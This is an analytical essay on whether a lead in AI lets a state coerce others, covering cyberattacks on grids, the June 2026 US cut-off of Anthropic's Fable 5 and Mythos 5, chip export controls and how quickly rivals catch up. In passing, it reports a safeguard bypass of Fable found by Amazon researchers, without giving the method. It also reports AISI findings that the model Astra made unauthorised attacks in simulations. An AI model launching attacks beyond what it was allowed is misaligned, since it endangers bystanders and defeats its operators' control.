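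Industrial systems are usually harder to update than websites. A power station may run the same controllers for 20 years, and its engineers may have to wait for a planned shutdown before changing anything. Some controllers can be attacked without a software flaw. Help Net Security describes Iran-linked hackers who reached American controllers over the open internet, using the manufacturer's own software, and changed the readings that operators saw. Owners can stop such attacks by taking the controllers off the internet, without needing an AI model to find flaws first.

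### Whether a lead of months favours attack or defence

The leader's advantage in access to hacking tools is short-lived. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can run, matched on its cyber tests closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

During those months the leader has to decide what to do with each flaw it finds. If it publishes a fix, its rival can install the fix too. If it keeps the flaw secret for use in an attack, its own hospitals and power companies stay exposed wherever they run the same software. Someone else may also find the flaw, as the security firm Wiz did when it independently found the PHP flaws. This dilemma disappears when the rival uses software that the leader does not. As China replaces American products with its own, American agencies may have more flaws they can exploit without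 endangering Americans.

The best argument that an AI lead would enable such an attack is that access can outlast the lead. A state could use a few months of superiority to plant hidden access in hundreds of networks, as Volt Typhoon did more slowly, and keep it after the rival's AI had caught up. But the rival could use its better AI to search its own networks. If it finds and closes 10 per cent of the remaining footholds each month, about 48 of every 100 are left after seven months. If AI raises the monthly rate to 30 per cent, about eight are left.

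Defenders' prospects are better over several years. Developers can use AI to find flaws before they release software, and each fix permanently removes a flaw from every copy that receives it. Daniel expects a chaotic period followed by more secure software. He also says that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, so an increase in discoveries does not mean an equal increase in attacks. This improvement depends on owners replacing old systems, which many utilities cannot easily afford.

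A lead of a few months therefore probably favours attack at first, because AI speeds up break-ins more than repairs. The advantage is greatest against poorly run systems and for outages that last hours or days. The case that it would let a state black out a large country for months is much weaker, because the attacker would still have to stay hidden in many networks, understand each one and destroy equipment that is hard to replace. A lead would also do little to protect a state that neglected its own utilities, since a weaker rival could retaliate with simple attacks.

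Short outages can still matter in a war. In February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine. In October that year, its hackers caused a power cut at the same time as a large missile attack. A few hours without power at ports, railways and airfields might delay an army when delay would harm it most.

### Whether the threat could be used to coerce

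Cyber access is hard to use as a threat because once a state proves that it has access, the victim can remove it. If the state tells a power company which computers it controls, the company can disconnect them the same day. A secret method of tracking submarines is hard to use as a threat for the same reason.

A state could reveal some of its access to a rival's infrastructure and keep the rest. Suppose it has footholds in 20 power companies and briefly switches off one of them as a warning. The other 19 start searching, and each has an 80 per cent chance of finding the intruder. On average, about four footholds remain. The state will not know for certain which ones still work, and the victim may doubt that any do.

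A vague threat avoids this problem and may be enough to deter. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a secret meeting in Geneva, had linked the hacking of American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. The United States did not publicly abandon Taiwan, but any president deciding whether to fight for it would have to consider the risk of blackouts at home. A vague threat would be much less useful for forcing a rival to act, which requires a specific demand and a deadline.

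A large and continuing lead in AI could change this. If the leader could break back in faster than the victim could shut it out, it would lose almost nothing by revealing one foothold. It could turn off a city's power on Monday and, after engineers repaired the flaw, turn it off again on Thursday by another route. Astra's results do not show that any state can do this to a well-defended grid. It would take a model far better at avoiding detection, and the leader would have to stay ahead while its rival disconnected vital equipment and returned to manual control.

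Criminals already coerce companies through cyberattacks. In 2021 a gang locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the American East Coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days and paid $4.4 million. The gang had already done the damage, offered a way to undo it, and asked for much less than the shutdown was costing. A state demanding territory or the end of an AI programme would be asking for far more, and its promise to make no further demands would be harder to believe.

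The victim can also retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its population or infrastructure. That threat may not be believable after a brief power cut, but it becomes more believable as the damage grows. The attacks most likely to force a nuclear-armed state to give in are therefore also the most dangerous to carry out.

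The attacker also cannot be sure of hitting only its target. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and caused about $10 billion of damage by the American government's estimate. AI could make such accidents more likely. AISI has reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government that used such a model against a rival's power grid might also end up attacking an ally.

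Ukraine's experience suggests that even severe damage to infrastructure may not bring political surrender. Russian hackers caused blackouts there in 2015 and 2016, but Russia won no visible concession. From October 2022, Russian missiles and drones damaged the grid far more than the hackers had, and Ukraine kept fighting. But Ukraine was resisting an invasion, and a country facing a smaller demand might give way. A small state with old utilities, few engineers and no ally willing to retaliate would be the most exposed.

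## Whether cutting off access to AI works as coercion

A state that leads in AI can hurt another country by cutting off its access to AI. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) why only a few states have this power. Networks for payments, data and trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the one with the most users. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what others do through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut them out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

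One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange foreign payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The disconnection and an oil embargo helped cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions.

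The pressure on Iran was coercion because the governments applying it wanted something Iran could give them. A cut-off with no demand attached is denial, however much harm it does. Judging whether an AI cut-off has worked as coercion requires knowing what the sender demanded, whether the target conceded it, and what the sender lost by trying.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block most hacking requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and that 24 hours of hurried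 talks followed.

The two sides disagree about those talks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says officials gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow problem (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

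At 5.21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

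Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave no evidence for this risk. The regulation he cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada.

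Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, later found the flaws in Amazon's report too. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one working attack that Fable had produced. If that is right, blocking this technique withheld only what Chinese intelligence could get at home. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and Sacks described the flaw as enabling a working cyberweapon.

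On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

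Lutnick reserved the right in the first letter to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reports that the second letter also left him free to reimpose restrictions.

### The disputed legal basis

American export law covers sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, as well as "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States reveals controlled technology to a foreigner there. Answering a foreigner's prompt is not obviously either of these, because the user sees a reply while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that regulators had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

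The Commerce Department could point to distillation, in which a foreign developer trains a similar model on enough of the original model's answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework plausible, suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those that help someone carry out a cyberattack. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and whether they could was in dispute.

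The House had also acted as though the law did not reach this far when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use. Two Democratic and two Republican House members later asked in a letter whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the law requires for new controls on emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

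An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case after foreign users regained access, so no court ruled on it. A future president could use the same power without knowing whether courts would uphold it.

### Whom the order coerced

Lutnick's order demanded nothing of any foreign government, so it denied foreigners access rather than coercing their governments. It may not have been aimed at foreigners. According to *The Economist*, in an article that appears in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, officials probably wanted both models off for everyone and used the rules on foreigners to do it. Christakis (2026) likewise argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other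 allies.

The order did coerce Anthropic, and it was compellence as Schelling described it, with the punishment imposed before the company complied. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. After the order, Anthropic withdrew the models, built the new filter and promised the government wider early access to future models.

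The Anthropic case is weak evidence that the same method would work on a state. Anthropic was under American jurisdiction, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and could not retaliate. It was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. A foreign government under similar pressure can tax American firms, withhold minerals or buy elsewhere.

The order harmed the United States out of proportion to what it gained. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, and many of its researchers are foreigners. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, because defenders were using the models to find flaws. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was still unclear when the restrictions were lifted what Anthropic had changed to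 meet the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The same week, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of customers at the government's request.

The cut-off also made later American threats more believable, because every government now knows that Washington can switch off a leading model in an evening. But a target gives way only if it expects that doing so will settle the dispute, and later American promises became less believable because the secretary can change the list at any time.

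### Chip controls on China

American chip controls are older and matter more. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technology. The United States did not offer to sell China the chips if it changed its behaviour, so these controls too were denial rather than coercion.

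The controls have partly worked as denial. Huawei still produces a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, mainly because Chinese firms cannot buy the best chipmaking machines and memory. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure, since nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls.

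Chinese firms have also got around the rules by smuggling chips and renting access to chips abroad. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American companies have lost sales because of the restrictions. In the spring of 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter.

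The controls became a bargaining tool in 2025, and the United States made concessions too. In April, after new American tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths. In July Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, which Lutnick said was part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded with much broader restrictions on rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping, each side suspended its new measures for a year. BIS (2025) set its own suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended.

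If coercion is judged by whether a demand wins a concession, the United States gained something for its chips, mostly renewed access to minerals that China had sold freely before the dispute. By then, the controls had changed from a way to deny access into something each side could trade, and China also controlled supplies that the United States needed.

Selling more chips later may not restore American leverage either. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell some AI chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A few months earlier, Chinese regulators had reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Threatening to withhold chips puts less pressure on a government that already turns down chips it could buy.

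### Pressure on the countries in between

The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100s. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

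Suppliers also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some American-owned operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement unless only preapproved entities take part. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will consider applications to supply the restricted data centres case by case. Case-by-case review gives Washington more to bargain with than a flat ban would.

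The rule uses both powers that Farrell and Newman describe. A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a forbidden use. American officials can therefore learn a good deal about who rents computing power in Johor or São Paulo without owning anything there.

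Buyers of chips used to be fairly safe from being cut off once the chips had arrived, but this is changing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), owners of chips already installed abroad sometimes need American permission to start renting them to a Chinese firm. Data centres that already serve such firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

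This rule has its own legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that it had no authority over providing computing power, and that the agency lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming the law needed changing. The new rule also abolishes a control on model parameters that the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 and nobody enforced, so Washington may have to use another improvised letter if it wants to withhold a model again.

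The November rule is still a policy of denial towards China, but it comes closer to coercion towards the countries in between. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. It is implicitly demanding that these governments police their own data centres.

Malaysia had already made some concessions. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, and shortly before the November rule it announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure may not explain all of this, since Malaysia has its own reasons to track data centres' power use, but the American demand was easy to meet and the chips were hard to replace.

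### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members get access to shared AI investment opportunities. In July 2026 Xi launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

In August, Reuters reported on a leaked draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), the State Department wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," meaning that these countries cannot belong to both camps.

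The draft makes a clear demand, which the June order did not. For most recipients the demand is deterrence, since they can comply by staying out of the Chinese organisation. For Kazakhstan, the only country in both camps, it is compellence, because Kazakhstan would have to publicly leave one of them. Kazakhstan has some protection because it sells critical minerals, and by expelling it the United States would lose part of what it set up Pax Silica to secure.

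No country has publicly made a concession in response. The letter was still a draft when Reuters reported on it, and a country that stays out of the Chinese body may never have meant to join. The penalty is also mild, because the draft as reported does not threaten the chips or cloud services that a country already uses. Losing those would be much more frightening than losing a share of future investment projects.

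Washington could lose more than the letter suggests. Many governments want both American chips and cheap Chinese models, and so far they have been able to have both. Making them choose might strengthen ties with the closest allies but push away countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, which already need licences for American chips.

### How other governments responded to the June order

European officials treated the order as a breach of trust between partners. The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist,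 and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right called for Europe to have its own AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

The European Commission published Europe's main plan for this, the Tech Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The order gave the package more political support but did not cause it. The package consists of a second Chips Act, a law that sorts cloud and AI infrastructure into four levels of sovereignty, an open-source software strategy, and a plan for digitalisation and AI in energy (DigiconAsia, 2026).

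The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts called the cut-off a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do. Europe's AI companies have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. The Straits Times article reports that American computing power is perhaps 15 times Europe's, with much more investment to come. It also reports that OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April because of regulation and expensive energy. A British government could change both without building a frontier model.

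Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. He said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing so if they did not "build out and diversify". This is a call for more suppliers rather than for self-sufficiency, which would cost much more.

In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) said that a model businesses around the world had built their work on had disappeared overnight. The Indian government had been subsidising computing power and Indian-made models through its IndiaAI Mission since 2024, so here too the cut-off strengthened an existing policy.

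The Gulf monarchies have mostly bargained for American supply instead of trying to replace it. American officials had long worried that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the Emirati national security adviser, would pass technology to China. In late 2023 its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its holdings in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company, provided both met security and reporting rules.

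G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is the clearest case of AI access working as a means of pressure. It dropped its Chinese suppliers as Washington wanted, and the United States lost very little. But Washington offered a large reward as well as making a threat, and its demand covered only whose equipment G42 used. Abu Dhabi kept its oil trade and most of its other business with China.

### Whether customers can go elsewhere

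William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, thinks that overly strict controls drive buyers to other suppliers and lead other countries to develop alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites, powerful computers, encryption and semiconductors. After the United States tightened its rules on satellites in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts. Reinsch also thinks unrestricted export is unsafe, because some of the technology would end up in China and Russia.

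His examples apply better to models than to chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and anyone can already download a fairly good Chinese model. But running one for millions of people takes a great many chips, and nobody outside the American supply chain can yet provide them in large numbers. A customer who leaves an American model may therefore still depend on American hardware.

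The June cut-off was too short to show whether customers would leave, but a rough calculation shows why most of them might stay. Suppose the best American model is worth $100 a day to a hospital in Lyon and a downloadable model is worth $80. If the hospital switched for good, it would lose $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. If it stayed and had one 18-day cut-off without a backup, it would lose $1,800. If it kept the downloadable model ready as a backup, it would lose $360 plus the cost of maintaining it.

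On these figures, the hospital should keep buying from the American company and pay for a backup. American firms would lose almost no sales, but Washington's leverage over the hospital would shrink by four-fifths, because a cut-off would cost the hospital $20 a day instead of $100. Cut-offs can therefore weaken the threat of future cut-offs long before they drive customers to a rival.

Cutting off models also hurts faster than cutting off chips. A company can switch off a model within hours, which makes this useful in a crisis, but users with a backup can recover almost as fast. A country that stops receiving chips is little affected at first because the ones it has keep working. The damage grows over two or three years as other countries install better chips, which gives the target time to smuggle or rent chips, build its own, or retaliate.

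A second-best model is a poor substitute in cybersecurity, as The Straits Times article points out. If an attacker's model finds one flaw that the defender's older model misses, the attacker gets in. Allies might therefore concede more for access to the best defensive tools than for a better office assistant. But allies that were cut off would be slower to fix their networks, which could expose the United States too, because it shares software, military plans and intelligence with them. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations adds that allies will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning.

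## Whether an AI lead would last

A threat to cut off access to AI weakens as the target finds alternatives, so the value of AI dominance depends on how long the leader stays ahead. Some researchers think a modest lead could grow until one country produces almost everything in the world. Others expect rivals to keep copying the best models within months, and the cost of staying ahead to weaken the leader.

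### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a lead might keep growing. Davidson wrote the post for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He considers only economic growth. If one country produced over 99 per cent of the world's output, it could have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

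Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do nearly all work. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines but can't quickly get more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on building AI and robot workers, and their output would pay for more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

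He illustrates the idea with a formula for a country's output in year t:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. As kY0t approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output heads towards infinity. No real economy could do that, so the formula can only describe the years before growth runs into physical limits.

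Suppose the world consists of two blocs that do not trade or share technology, one starting with 60 units of output and the other with 40. If k is 1/1,800, the larger bloc starts out growing at 3.3 per cent a year and the smaller one at 2.2 per cent, and the larger bloc's output goes to infinity at year 30.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Shares of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
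| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% and 40% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% and 33% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% and 14% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% and 2% |

The smaller bloc never gets poorer, and its output almost triples, but it still ends up economically insignificant beside its rival. Most of the change comes very late, so the larger bloc's advantage would look unremarkable for the first 15 years.

The result depends heavily on the starting shares. A bloc that starts with 60 per cent of world output reaches 90 per cent once its own output has grown 16-fold, while one that starts with 51 per cent needs 196-fold growth. If growth reached its limits before then, a bloc with a narrow majority would never become dominant.

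### What could stop it

The first difficulty Davidson considers is that other countries could trade with one another. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the rest of the world would form a bloc three times as large and, on this formula, would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output for its size to be an advantage. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

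No country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it would recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It could also move production home gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. The argument about a sudden break seems too optimistic, because the losses would probably not be equal. A country that could no longer make chips might lose its lead in AI before it had rebuilt the industry.

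Members of a coalition that outgrew the rest might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has reason not to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a coalition together, and a single country can forbid half of its economy from breaking away.

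Of the reasons an AI lead might not last, Davidson takes diffusion most seriously. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power. Davidson says even this graph made it much easier for others to build similar models.

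American companies would spread the technology even without espionage. Suppose they have the best AI and a German company has skilled workers and a factory. Both sides would gain by working together, so the AI might teach the Germans to build a new kind of robot. The factory and the robots would be in Germany, and the next generation of robots would probably start there too. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, most of the profit could also stay in Germany.

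Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The US government would have to forbid sales that would make Americans richer, including sales to other democracies. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to AI itself to leave authoritarian countries behind. It could also happen after a coup, if a small group used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

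### Whether copying would speed up too

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates the diffusion of technology to other countries. If AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, German engineers still working at human speed might buy a new American robot, take it apart, and spend a year learning to make it, while the leader made a century's worth of progress. On the same assumption, Kokotajlo argues, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary military progress. He also expects less leaking and spying, because few humans would know anything secret once AI did the research.

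Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too. Someone copying a machine starts with clues that its inventor lacked, so AI ought to speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would keep its best AI for itself, and that anything six months older might be too weak to help much. Davidson accepted that copying could then be too slow.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether the leader's advantage would extend to factories. Davidson thinks AI progress might slow while the physical economy still had years of rebuilding ahead. Followers would then have AI about as good as the leader's and time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects rapid AI progress and the rebuilding to overlap, so that the leader would control most of the useful machinery before anyone else had comparable AI.

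The Netherlands might keep some bargaining power through ASML. Davidson suggests that the company could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months, and work with whoever came second. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy the company, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. All three would be easier if the Dutch government did not intervene.

### How far behind the followers are

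Open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly capabilities reach everyone else. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months.

The lag on hacking tasks seems to be somewhat longer. AISI based its July estimate of four to seven months on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. By mid-October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had earlier done much worse than those models in a joint British and American test of exploiting flaws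 in the Chrome browser.

These figures may make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, since some testers run open-weight models through outside companies that may degrade the models' performance.

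A lag also measures past progress better than it predicts future progress. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the lag at 51 does not show how long GLM-5.2's makers would need to match that.

Older comparisons do not show a steadily growing lead. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 then appeared four months after the first preview of o1, though it did not fully catch up. The increase from three months to four in Epoch AI's estimates could be an early sign that the lead is growing, but is too small to establish a trend.

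Distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps followers keep their lag short. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The leader can limit distillation by closing accounts and hiding the steps of a model's reasoning, but if it sells to the public, it must still show customers the answers. Followers can distill a model only once it exists and they can use it, so a leader could prevent this by keeping its best model secret, but it would lose sales.

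Theft could let a lagging state catch up overnight, since whoever has a model's parameters has the model. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's parameters. Known cases involve designs and documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A state that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it, and would have to steal again when the leader built a better one.

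Chips are the main reason a follower may copy the latest model and still fall behind. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in an essay in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that software may be easy to reproduce, but the hardware, infrastructure and skilled workforce behind it are much harder to replicate. They advise Washington to plan for both the possibility that catching up is easy and the possibility that it is hard. Even if it proved hard and China was not yet racing, they expect China would start "overnight" once the United States reached superintelligence.

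### Why the same lag could matter more

How much of an advantage a four-month lead gives depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a leader that is four months ahead has 2 to the power of 4/12, or 1.26 times, the follower's capability. If it doubles every month, the leader has 2 to the power of 4, or 16 times as much. With a seven-month lead, the leader has 1.5 times the follower's capability under yearly doubling and 128 times under monthly doubling.

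The lag might not stay the same, though. If copying also became 12 times faster, four months would shrink to about ten days, and the leader would again be only 1.26 times ahead. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether the lag would shrink. AI could help a follower understand someone else's model faster, but it would do less to speed up export licensing or power station construction. A follower that has enough chips and electricity before growth accelerates is therefore in a much better position than one that has to get them afterwards.

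A 16-fold advantage in capability would not necessarily give the leader 16 times as much power. It might be decisive in breaking into a well-defended network but of little use in holding a city. Still, past lags are a poor guide to a period of very rapid progress, because followers could remain four months behind, as they are now, and become far weaker relative to the leader.

### The case that a lead in models will matter less

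Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such rapid growth will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. Researchers first invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. Faster invention does little to speed up organisational change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine.

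Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research itself to face similar delays. A model can practise programming millions of times a day, but a company can't test a new cancer drug or a self-driving car on the public that often. Regulators and customers want evidence, and collecting it takes time. If they are right, a rival whose models are a few months behind has years to adopt the technology before the leader gains a large economic advantage.

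Unlike electric motors, AI may be able to redesign a factory. It can write the new software, train the staff and plan the production line, but someone still has to approve the plan, pay for it and stop production during the changes. Similarly, AI helped researchers find an attack using the PHP flaws in days, but the fix took months.

Slow adoption is a better argument against economic dominance than against a military or cyber edge, because a government can give the best AI to its own hackers before hospitals and factories adopt it.

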